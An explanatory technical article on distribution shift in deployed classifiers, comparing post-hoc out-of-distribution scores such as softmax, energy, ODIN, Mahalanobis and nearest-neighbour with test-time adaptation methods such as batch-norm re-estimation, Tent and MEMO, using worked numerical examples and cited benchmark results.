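# Test-time adaptation and post-hoc scoring for deployed models under distribution shift

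## What goes wrong when a deployed model's inputs change?

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed collection of examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. Once the model is deployed, nobody controls its inputs, and they may differ from the data it learned from. This difference is called *distribution shift*. The accuracy and alarm rates that the developers measured on the old data may not hold on the new data.

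Engineers have two broad responses. *Post-hoc scoring* leaves the trained model unchanged and scores how familiar each input looks, so that a person can check the unfamiliar ones. *Test-time adaptation* uses incoming inputs to adjust the system while it is running, for example by changing the model's weights or the threshold for an alarm, usually without the correct answers. Which response makes sense depends a good deal on what has changed.

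### Three kinds of change

A classifier assigns each input x to one class y from a fixed list. In *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when pedestrians look different but still belong to the same class. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, does not. Blurred cameras, unexpectedly heavy fog, and a software module that reports Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit also cause covariate shift.

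In *label shift*, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, when 0.1% of the patients in the training data have the disease. In January the same predictor predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The change in prevalence affects how likely a patient with a given X-ray is to have pneumonia. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about a 4% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and about a 68% chance when it is 5%. A model still fitted to August's prevalence will underdiagnose in January, which is why Lipton and colleagues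 suspect that the true January rate in their example is above 5%.

The third change is the arrival of classes that were absent from training. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that encounters a Chinese traffic sign with a sign detector developed for the European market. Every label the detector can assign to that sign is wrong.

Inputs of this last kind are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, or outliers. An *in-distribution* (ID) input belongs to one of the training classes, even if its appearance has drifted. This use of "out-of-distribution" is narrower than the literal meaning, since a night-time photograph also lies outside a distribution of daytime ones. The distinction is useful because a better-adapted model could classify the night-time pedestrian correctly, whereas no training class is correct for the Chinese sign. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set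 Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as two independent axes, so an input can have both, as a Chinese sign in fog does.

The names for these shifts are not used consistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with a newly added class, whereas the method of Lipton and colleagues requires every class seen in deployment to have appeared in training. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines "semantic shift" as any change in the label distribution and then ties it to unseen classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the same term for unseen classes and sets label shift aside as mostly a by-product of how people curate data. An epidemic is a fairly good counterexample, since it changes how common a disease is. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024),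 a survey of more than 400 papers, lists two further types: concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, and conditional shift, where the appearance of each class changes but the class proportions do not. Xiao and Snoek report that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift.

Someone who has only unlabelled inputs cannot tell from them alone which of these has happened. Lipton and colleagues state that correcting the model is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

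### From an input to a score

A neural classifier's layers turn an image into *features*, a list of numbers that summarise the input. The last part of the network, the *head*, turns the features into an output. A classification head outputs one number per class, the *logits*, and a larger logit means stronger support for that class. One network can have several heads that use the same features. Xiao and Snoek describe designs in which a main head classifies and an auxiliary head performs a second task that needs no human labels.

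The *softmax* function converts logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. *Entropy* measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. In the example it is 0.27 (with natural logarithms), and it would reach its maximum of 1.10 if the three classes were equally likely.

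Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the *known* classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". The European sign detector therefore has to divide all its probability among European signs, and it often doesn't spread that probability thinly enough for high entropy to reveal its uncertainty. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, note that deep classifiers tend to give confident predictions on anomalous inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cite earlier work that found the same for images no person could recognise. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because only the differences count. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar.

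A detector gives each input a single *OOD score*. The simplest choice is the largest softmax probability. Below, a higher score means a more familiar input, and the detector flags an input as OOD when its score falls below a *threshold*. Some authors, including Hendrycks and colleagues, negate the score, so that a higher score means a less familiar input. The two conventions are equivalent, but confusing them makes it easy to misread a formula.

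### Two errors that share a name

A detector can wrongly flag an in-distribution (ID) input or wrongly accept an outlier. Either error may be called a "false positive", depending on which class a paper treats as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of outliers that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags.

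Papers still disagree about what "false positive" means. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted outliers as false positives, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts clean inputs that trigger an alarm. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "false positives" for accepted outliers and "false alarms" for flagged in-distribution inputs. The ambiguity matters most for guarantees, because a system could meet a limit under one definition and far exceed it under the other. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, aim to keep the false positive rate below 5%, meaning that few outliers are accepted. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in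 Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also sets a limit on the false positive rate, but there it means that few ordinary inputs trigger an alarm.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags as outliers, and the *miss rate* is the share of outliers that it accepts. Lowering the threshold reduces the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by two numbers. *FPR95* is the share of outliers a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random outlier. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC measures ranking over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses just one, as *OOD-RL-Bench* points out.

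### A worked example

Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate the choice of a threshold with two normal distributions, both with standard deviation 1. ID scores have mean 4, and outliers' scores have mean 0. In any normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 4 − 1.645 = 2.355 accepts 95% of ID inputs. That threshold is 2.355 standard deviations above the outliers' mean, so it also accepts about 1% of outliers, which is the FPR95. AUROC is 99.8%, and the detector looks excellent by both metrics.

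If fog makes familiar classes look less familiar and the mean ID score drops from 4 to 3, the unchanged threshold is only 0.645 standard deviations below the new mean, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 26%. The miss rate stays the same because the outliers' scores have not changed. An operator who receives 1,000 inputs, ten of them outliers, now gets about 257 false alarms instead of about 50, and still has the same ten outliers to find.

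This barely shows up in the standard metrics. AUROC falls from 99.8% to 98.3%. FPR95 worsens from about 1% to about 9%, but a researcher who computes it on the foggy data first lowers the threshold to 1.355 to accept 95% of ID inputs again. The 26% would appear only if the researcher kept the old threshold, as a deployed system does by default.

Suppose instead that the ID scores keep their mean of 4, but a new kind of outlier appears that is more like the training classes and has a mean score of 2. The threshold is now 0.355 standard deviations above the outliers' mean, and the miss rate rises from about 1% to about 36%. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, and the operator gets, if anything, slightly fewer alarms than before.

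The two failures require opposite changes to the threshold. In the fog, lowering it to 1.355 restores a 5% false-alarm rate but means missing about 9% of the original outliers. Against the new outliers, the threshold must rise to 3.645 to reduce the miss rate to 5%, and about 36% of ID inputs then raise an alarm. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and only a better score or a better model can reduce the overlap between the curves.

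The two versions of FPR95 are not interchangeable. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share of outliers caught at 95% and report the false-alarm rate. Because the two curves above have equal width, both versions give the same figure, about 1%. If the outliers' scores spread out to a standard deviation of 2, the miss rate at 95% ID acceptance is about 12%, but the false-alarm rate at 95% outlier detection is about 24%.

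Label shift can also change a detector's false-alarm rate, even when the inputs within each class look the same as before. Guarrera and colleagues found that a single threshold produces quite different false-alarm rates for different classes. If one class has a rate of 2% and another 8%, the overall rate is 5% when the two are equally common and 6.8% when the second is four times as common as the first. In their simulations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, random changes in the class mix moved the overall rate by around one percentage point from its 5% target. This effect is modest compared with the fog example, but ID inputs usually make up most of the traffic, so even a one-point increase can mean many extra alarms. Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

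The bell curves in the toy example probably understate the problem. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, thresholds that accept 95% of ID inputs have miss rates of 60% to 96%. Balachandran, an independent researcher, measured the effect of drift in ID scores. He set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate and got 19.4% on average across 96 settings with image, text and document models. The cause was a change in how widely individual features varied, and shifting the features back to their old average recovered none of the gap. Real drift therefore need not be a simple shift of the whole curve, and a correction that would fix the toy example may fail on real data.

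### What can change during use

Pure post-hoc scoring changes nothing after deployment. Adaptation can act at several points, and each needs different information. Xiao and Snoek sort methods by what changes, and include some that alter the input or the prompt given to a larger model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts them by the data they use: one small batch in isolation, a stream that passes once, or an entire unlabelled test set that the method can go over repeatedly. The data setting matters because a method that uses what it learned from one batch on the next can also repeat its mistakes.

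The table covers the five places where change matters most for detecting outliers. *Normalisation statistics* are the averages and variances that many networks use to rescale their features between layers. A *memory bank* is a store of features from past inputs that a detector reads and updates.

| What changes | What the change does | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation statistics | Rescales features to suit the current inputs | Averages and variances of recent unlabelled inputs |
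| Weights | Alters how the network computes its features or predictions | Unlabelled inputs and a training signal computed from them, such as entropy or an auxiliary task |
| Heads | Alters how the network turns features into outputs | Features of unlabelled inputs, with the model's own predicted labels or a second task |
| Scores | Corrects the familiarity number while the weights stay fixed | Features or scores of other inputs, often from a memory bank |
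| Threshold | Moves the cut-off for an alarm | Recent unlabelled scores, or experts' labels for some inputs |

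## How does post-hoc scoring work, and how does adaptation differ from it?

A post-hoc detector runs an input through the trained classifier and reduces the logits or features to a single number, the score. The model's class predictions stay the same, so the score can flag an image of a pedestrian in fog but can't help the model classify it correctly.

### Scores from the logits

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). With logits z, it is

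S_MSP(x) = max_i exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The experiments in that paper already showed that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence when read in isolation. The baseline instead compares the probability across inputs, since familiar inputs tend to get higher values than outliers.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

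S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

They define the energy itself as the negative of this quantity, so a familiar input has low energy and a high score. (Their general formula includes a temperature, which is 1 here.)

Suppose a three-class model produces the logits (6, 2, 1) for one input and (10, 6, 5) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both inputs have a maximum softmax probability of 0.976. Their energy scores are 6.02 and 10.02. A short rearrangement connects the two scores:

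log S_MSP(x) = z_max − S_energy(x)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for in-distribution (ID) inputs, and Liu and colleagues argue that subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID inputs and outliers. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a maximum probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number from SVHN, another standard dataset. The energy scores for the same two images were 11.19 and 7.11.

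Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the scores of familiar inputs. The usual training loss for an input of class y is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y, and reducing it pushes z_y up. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly reward high logits overall.

Results for another score also cast doubt on how much the overall level of the logits explains. In *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fan, Liu and colleagues tested a score that measures how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution. For C classes, it equals the energy score minus the average logit minus log C. Only the gaps between logits affect it, so it gives both toy inputs the same value, 1.93. Yet its miss rates were within 0.01 percentage points of the energy score's in every reported comparison. The average logit probably varied little between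 inputs in their networks. If so, pairs like the toy one are rare in practice, and the energy score in effect compares the largest logit with all the others, whereas the maximum softmax probability depends almost entirely on how the largest logit compares with the next-largest ones. That difference may be enough to explain why the energy score does better.

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes that balance by dividing every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. For example, one input might have the logits (8, 3, 3) and another (8, 4, −8). At T = 1, the first has the higher maximum probability, 0.987 against 0.982, because the gap between its two largest logits is wider. At T = 10, the order reverses, 0.45 against 0.53, because the second input's very low third logit now also affects the comparison.

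ODIN also alters the input slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S_MSP(x; T))

S_ODIN(x) = S_MSP(x̃; T)

The gradient ∇_x gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the score, and ε sets the size of the step. Liang and colleagues found that the step tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers. On a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the miss rate on cropped TinyImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The class prediction still comes from the original image. Fan and colleagues mistakenly describe ODIN as adding perturbed images to training, but the method needs no change to training.

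It is less clear how much of ODIN's gain an operator could expect, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each outlier dataset using 1,000 images from that same dataset. They report that the choice of tuning outliers doesn't seem to matter. Lee, Lee and colleagues object in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that an operator often has no outliers to tune on in advance. Fan and colleagues set ε to zero in their tests on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the perturbation didn't help. The energy score has no settings to tune, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts among its advantages.

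Activation-shaping methods such as ReAct and ASH make small changes to a network's activations at inference time so that an existing score better separates in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

### Scores from the features

Other scores use the features instead of the logits. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The *Mahalanobis* score of an input with features h is

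S_Maha(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared distance to the closest class average, measured relative to the normal spread in each direction. Suppose familiar features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between them. A point 3 units from the closest average scores −1 if it lies in the first direction and −9 if it lies in the second.

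The formula assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example:

S_kNN(x) = −‖h/‖h‖ − h_(k)‖

Dividing h by its length gives every feature vector length 1, and h_(k) is the k-th nearest training vector after the same rescaling. The two scores can disagree when a class's examples form separate clusters. For example, if a class has a single feature whose values cluster around −3 and +3, the class average is 0, where there are no examples. An outlier at 0 gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, but it is about 3 units from its nearest neighbour.

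The nearest-neighbour method needs more storage than the Mahalanobis score. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so storing 2,048 features for every image at four bytes each takes about 10 gigabytes. The class averages and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes.

Lee and colleagues' experiments also show how much a method's best reported result can depend on additions to its basic formula. They trained a ResNet, another common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the outliers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the maximum softmax probability missed 67.5% of outliers, the basic Mahalanobis score 45.5% and ODIN 13.5%. Adding an ODIN-style perturbation reduced the Mahalanobis score's miss rate to 7.7%, and combining scores from several layers as well reduced it to 3.6%.

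### How fixed scores perform

Fan and colleagues tested several scores side by side, which gives a fairer comparison than the results in each method's own paper. The table gives each score's miss rate when 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs are accepted. The CIFAR figures are averages over six outlier datasets and the ImageNet figures over four. GradNorm computes its score from the network's gradients.

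| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.4% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| ODIN | 35.8% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| GradNorm | 59.8% | 86.6% | 54.7% |

GradNorm is the worst of the four methods on both CIFAR datasets and the best on ImageNet, so a method's rank on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. Even the best method on ImageNet misses more than half of the outliers. The range of 60% to 96% that Vishwakarma and colleagues cite is second-hand, from the 2022 edition of OpenOOD, and describes the methods of that time. The CIFAR-100 figures and most of the ImageNet ones fall within it.

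Average results hide how much detection performance depends on the type of outlier. Liang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on images of random noise, using two networks of the same design. It missed 0.3% of one type of noise with the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% with the one trained on CIFAR-100. ODIN reduced the second figure to 1.0%, but it did worse on natural images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it missed 17.3% of the TinyImageNet images when they were cropped to size and 44.3% when they were shrunk. Liang and colleagues think that cropped images look less like the training photographs than shrunken ones do because they show only a fragment of a scene. In their measurements, detection generally got harder as the outliers became more similar to the ID data.

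Which score performs better can also depend on the metric. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the energy score missed fewer outliers than the maximum softmax probability on all six outlier datasets, with miss rates from 8.3% on cropped scenes to 52.8% on textures. But its AUROC was lower on textures (85.2% against 88.5%) and slightly lower on SVHN. An operator who wanted a stricter threshold than the standard one might therefore do better with the maximum softmax probability.

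All of these experiments vary the outliers and leave the ID images clean, so they provide little evidence about drift in the appearance of familiar classes. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) provide some indirect evidence in *Tent*, where they found that the entropy of a classifier's predictions rises as artificial noise, blur and other image corruptions get more severe. Higher entropy generally goes with a lower maximum probability, so a softmax-based detector should score corrupted ID images as less familiar. This fits the excess false alarms that Balachandran measured at unchanged thresholds. Moving the threshold may not help much, because a blurred cat and an unknown animal can both produce a spread-out prediction.

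Some of those false alarms may still be useful, because Wang and colleagues also found that predictions with higher entropy are more often wrong. Flagging a badly blurred cat is reasonable if the operator wants a warning about likely mistakes, but it wastes a reviewer's time if the goal is to find unknown classes.

### What adaptation changes

Let θ stand for the model's weights, and A for anything else the score needs, such as class averages or stored training features. A post-hoc detector computes

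s_t = S(x_t; θ, A)

for the input x_t that arrives at time t. An adaptive system computes

s_t = S(x_t; θ_t, A_t)

where θ_t, A_t or both depend on inputs that the system has received. The post-hoc score depends on one input and a frozen model, so the same input always gets the same answer. In an adaptive system, the answer may also depend on which other inputs arrived and in what order.

For example, a normalisation layer subtracts an average from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. Suppose an image has the value 5 for some feature, and the training data had an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A frozen model always turns the 5 into 0.5. A system that recalculates the average from each batch gets 0.5 if the batch average is 4, but −1.5 if it is 8 (with the same standard deviation). The later layers then receive a different number, and the model may predict a different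 class even though the image and the learned weights are the same.

| | Post-hoc score | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | One input, the frozen model and sometimes training statistics | Usually other inputs as well, mostly without labels |
| Batches | None | Common, though some methods work on a single input |
| Extra cost | Almost none for softmax and energy scores, more for ODIN and nearest neighbours | Anything from a small regression to a gradient step per input |
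| Reproducing an answer | Needs the input and the detector's version | Also needs the system's state at that moment, or the earlier inputs in order |
| Auditing | A test stays valid for the detector until someone changes it | A test describes one state of a changing system |
| Reversal | Remove the detector, and the model is as before | Restore a saved state |

Post-hoc scoring leaves the network's weights frozen, but it doesn't always take less computation than adaptation. ODIN, a post-hoc method, runs the network forwards, calculates a gradient back to the pixels, and runs the network forwards again. Tent, the adaptation method of Wang and colleagues, needs one gradient per input in addition to the normal prediction.

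The difference in auditing is larger. An investigator who wants to know why a post-hoc detector accepted a particular scan six months ago can load the same version and run the scan again, but with an adaptive system this works only if the operator saved the state from that day or kept every earlier input in order. Reversing adaptation also takes some planning. Tent discards the normalisation statistics from training when it starts, so an operator needs a saved copy of the original model to go back to it, and restoring that copy doesn't undo decisions the system has already made.

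A drawback of reproducibility is that a fixed detector also repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly flags pedestrians in fog today, it will do so every foggy day until someone intervenes. Adaptation is attractive mainly because it can correct such mistakes without an engineer.

Fan and colleagues compare detection methods by the data they need:

| Approach | Access to training data | Access to test dataset | Cost |
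|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc detection | No | No | Low |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | No | High |
| Outlier detection | Yes | Yes | High |
| Test-time adaptation for OOD detection | No | Yes | Low |

Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of outliers. Outlier detection, in their sense, looks for unusual members of a whole dataset.

The first row needs a qualification. Softmax and energy scores don't use training data, but the Mahalanobis score needs averages calculated from it in advance, and the nearest-neighbour score keeps using features stored from it. A company that receives a model without its training data can therefore use softmax and energy scores but not the other two. The "low" entry in the last row applies to Fan and colleagues' method, which fits a linear regression to the scores, and not to adaptation in general.

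Access to the test data doesn't guarantee better detection. Fan and colleagues also tried three classical outlier detectors, which missed between 80% and 96% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 51% for the maximum softmax probability. They attribute this to the detectors' assumption that outliers are rare and scattered. One of their test sets had 10,000 outliers and 50,000 in-distribution images, and the outliers' features clustered much as those of an ordinary class would.

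### Borderline cases

Fan and colleagues' method keeps the network frozen, but the score it gives an image depends on the other images in the regression. They classify the method as test-time adaptation because it needs a batch of test data, though elsewhere they distinguish it from test-time adaptation because it doesn't adapt the model. An earlier paper on the same idea, *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), explains that it uses a batch because ordinary scores treat each input separately, without using information from the others. The method belongs with adaptation despite its frozen weights, because the dependence on other inputs is what matters to an auditor.

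Fan and colleagues defend the batch requirement by pointing out that researchers also need a batch to calculate FPR95 and AUROC. That applies to evaluation, but in deployment a post-hoc detector can judge a single image once an operator has set a threshold. Fan and colleagues' online version reduces this difference by processing small batches as they arrive.

Changing only the threshold is a milder change than updating the model's weights. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a system that adjusts the threshold using expert labels for some of the inputs, while the model and scoring formula stay fixed. The same image keeps the same score, but it may raise an alarm on Monday and not on Friday. To reproduce any decision, an auditor needs only a log of past thresholds, which is much smaller than a log of past weights.

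A system can also change its weights and still give the same answer to the same input every time. Liang and colleagues' survey of test-time adaptation describes a method called MEMO, which makes several altered copies of one input, averages the model's predictions for them, and trains the model to reduce the entropy of that average. Suppose a system updates its weights this way on one image, makes its prediction, and then restores the original weights before the next image, so that no information passes between images. If the altered copies are the same each time, the answer is too, and an auditor can reproduce it from the image and the original model. This is adaptation by any ordinary definition, but it is as repeatable as a post-hoc score. It takes more computation than a post-hoc score, and it can't use earlier foggy images to adapt to later ones.

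Engineers can also update a post-hoc detector deliberately. Lee and colleagues show that, given labelled examples of a new class, an engineer can add it to the Mahalanobis score by calculating the class's average and adjusting the shared covariance, without retraining the network. The detector's answers change only because a person released a new version, so an auditor has two fixed detectors to examine rather than one that changes with its inputs.

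Tent is clearly an adaptation method because it changes the model during use, although Vishwakarma and colleagues describe it as working "in a post-hoc manner without altering the trained model". Wang and colleagues, who introduced Tent, say that it works without altering *training*, meaning that it can start from any suitable classifier without a special training procedure. During use, it replaces the normalisation statistics and updates the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its features. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the other weights stay fixed, which may be why Tent was described as leaving the model unaltered. But they affect every layer that follows, and by default each update applies from the next batch onward. An operator who thought the model was frozen could approve it after a single test, even though the model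 in use would differ from the tested one after the first batch.

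## How can a model update its own weights from unlabelled inputs?

Training normally needs labels, because the loss compares each prediction with the right answer. A deployed model has no right answers, so an adaptation method has to get its signal from elsewhere. It can compare the features of current inputs with those of the training data, or compute a loss from the model's own predictions. (A third source, an auxiliary task with a head of its own, belongs to multi-head adaptation.)

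Researchers mostly test these methods on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. Every image still belongs to one of the 1,000 training classes, so the benchmark measures adaptation to covariate shift and contains no outliers.

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

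During training, a *batch-normalisation* layer computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel from the current batch. After training, it uses fixed values that summarise the whole training set, and these no longer match the inputs if, for example, fog lowers the contrast of every image.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct this by mixing the training statistics with those of the n images in the current batch:

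μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test

σ² = N/(N + n) · σ²_train + n/(N + n) · σ²_test

The constant N sets the weight given to the training statistics, measured in images. N = 0 discards them, and a very large N reproduces the frozen model. The method needs no loss or gradient. In the earlier example, with a training average of 4 and a batch average of 8, N = 16 and a batch of eight images give a mixed average of 5.33. The layer then passes on −0.17, which lies between the frozen model's 0.5 and the −1.5 of full replacement.

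This correction raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% when frozen to 48.6% with statistics from batches of eight, and to 50.7% with statistics from all the images that shared a corruption. With N = 0, the corrected model did worse than the frozen one on batches of fewer than about eight images, because so few images give poor estimates of the statistics. With N = 16, the correction improved accuracy even when the batch was a single image.

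The correction assumes that drift mostly changes the mean and variance of each channel. It also seems to matter less for models with very broad training. Schneider and colleagues tested networks that had first learned from 3.5 billion Instagram images, and there the gain disappeared. For the largest one, the mean corruption error rose from 45.7 to 47.3. (This metric, mCE, divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, so it is not a plain percentage of mistakes.)

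### Tent

Tent adds a loss to the replacement of statistics and uses it to train each normalisation layer's scale γ and shift β. For each batch of B images, the online loop runs as follows:

1. Pass the batch through the network, using the batch's own means and variances in every normalisation layer.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy, L = −(1/B) Σ_b Σ_c p_bc log p_bc, where p_bc is the probability of class c for image b.
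4. Update γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, where η is the step size.
5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The effect on a single prediction follows from the derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit:

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i (log p_i + H)

A step that lowers the entropy H tends to raise the logit of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and to lower the others. For the earlier prediction of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, the entropy is 0.27 and the cut-off is 76%, so only the first class's logit rises. Tent in effect treats the model's current prediction as correct. This can work because confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones. All the images share the same scales and shifts, so the changes driven by easy images presumably help the hard ones too.

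Wang and colleagues report an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C for Tent, compared with 49.9% for re-estimated statistics alone. The best result they cite for a network trained to be robust, without adaptation, is 47.4%. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, error fell from 40.8% to 17.3% with new statistics and to 14.3% with Tent, which means that the statistics did most of the work. (In the CIFAR test, Tent first adapted on the whole test set and then predicted.)

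Tent can also make a model less accurate. In one reported test, a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, misclassified 71.3% of the house numbers in SVHN before Tent and 79.8% after it. When most predictions are already wrong, making them more confident is more likely to do harm.

### MEMO

Tent needs a batch. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt to one image x at a time. For B randomly altered copies of the image, shifted or recoloured for instance, the average prediction is

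p̄(y) = (1/B) Σ_i p(y | x_i)

MEMO averages the model's predicted class probabilities over augmented copies of a test image. It takes one gradient step on all the model's weights to reduce the entropy of this average, H(p̄), then predicts the class of the unaltered image and restores the original weights.

The entropy of the average prediction can differ from the average entropy of the predictions. Suppose a model with two classes gives one altered copy of an input the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has entropy 0.325, so the average entropy is also 0.325, but the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has entropy 0.693. If the model became more confident in both answers, giving (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the average entropy would fall to 0.056, while the entropy of the average would stay at 0.693. The entropy of the average falls only if the predictions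 for the two copies come to agree. If both were (0.9, 0.1), it would be 0.325.

The objective is in fact the sum of two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/B) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

The first part is the average uncertainty. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each prediction lies from the average. In the example, 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368, so more than half of the loss comes from disagreement among the predictions.

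In the perfectly balanced case, the average sits at the peak of the entropy curve, where the slope is zero, so a gradient step would change nothing. With any imbalance, the loss favours the class with the higher average probability, whether or not it is correct. If the second copy gives (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.55, 0.45), and the loss favours moving both copies towards the first class, with a stronger pull on the second copy because it is less certain.

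It is less clear how much the agreement part adds in practice. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that instead minimises the average entropy of the model's predictions on the individual copies. On a robust vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), this version reduced mCE on ImageNet-C from 49.4 to 41.2, and MEMO reduced it to 40.6. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, the two versions performed almost equally well.

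For a plain ResNet-50, most of MEMO's gain came from the single-image normalisation statistics it includes by default. These alone lowered mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, and full MEMO reached 69.9. Tent, which learns from the whole stream, reached 54.4. MEMO does better than Tent when the inputs share no common corruption to learn. On ImageNet-A, Tent raised the transformer's error from 73.9% to 82.1%, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8%. Averaging the predictions for the altered copies without updating any weights gave a slightly lower error than MEMO, 68.9%.

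### Why entropy minimisation can collapse

A model can trivially minimise entropy by assigning every input to the same class with probability 1, which gives an entropy of zero. Tent tries to avoid trivial solutions by computing the loss over many images with shared parameters. This makes it hard for the model to give each image its own arbitrary class, but it can still give them all the same one.

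A toy case shows how this happens. Suppose there are two classes and two images, and the only adjustable parameter is a number b, added to the logit of class 1 for every image. The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 for the first image and 0.4 for the second, and both predictions are correct. The derivative of each image's entropy with respect to b is −z p(1 − p), where p is the probability of class 1 and z is its logit minus that of class 2. This gives −0.178 for the first image and +0.097 for the second. The sum is negative, so gradient descent on the total entropy raises b. As b rises, the first image's derivative becomes more negative and the second's falls towards zero. Once b passes 0.405, the model assigns the second image to class 1, and from then on both derivatives are negative, so b keeps rising. The total entropy falls from 1.28 towards zero, even though half of the predictions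 are now wrong.

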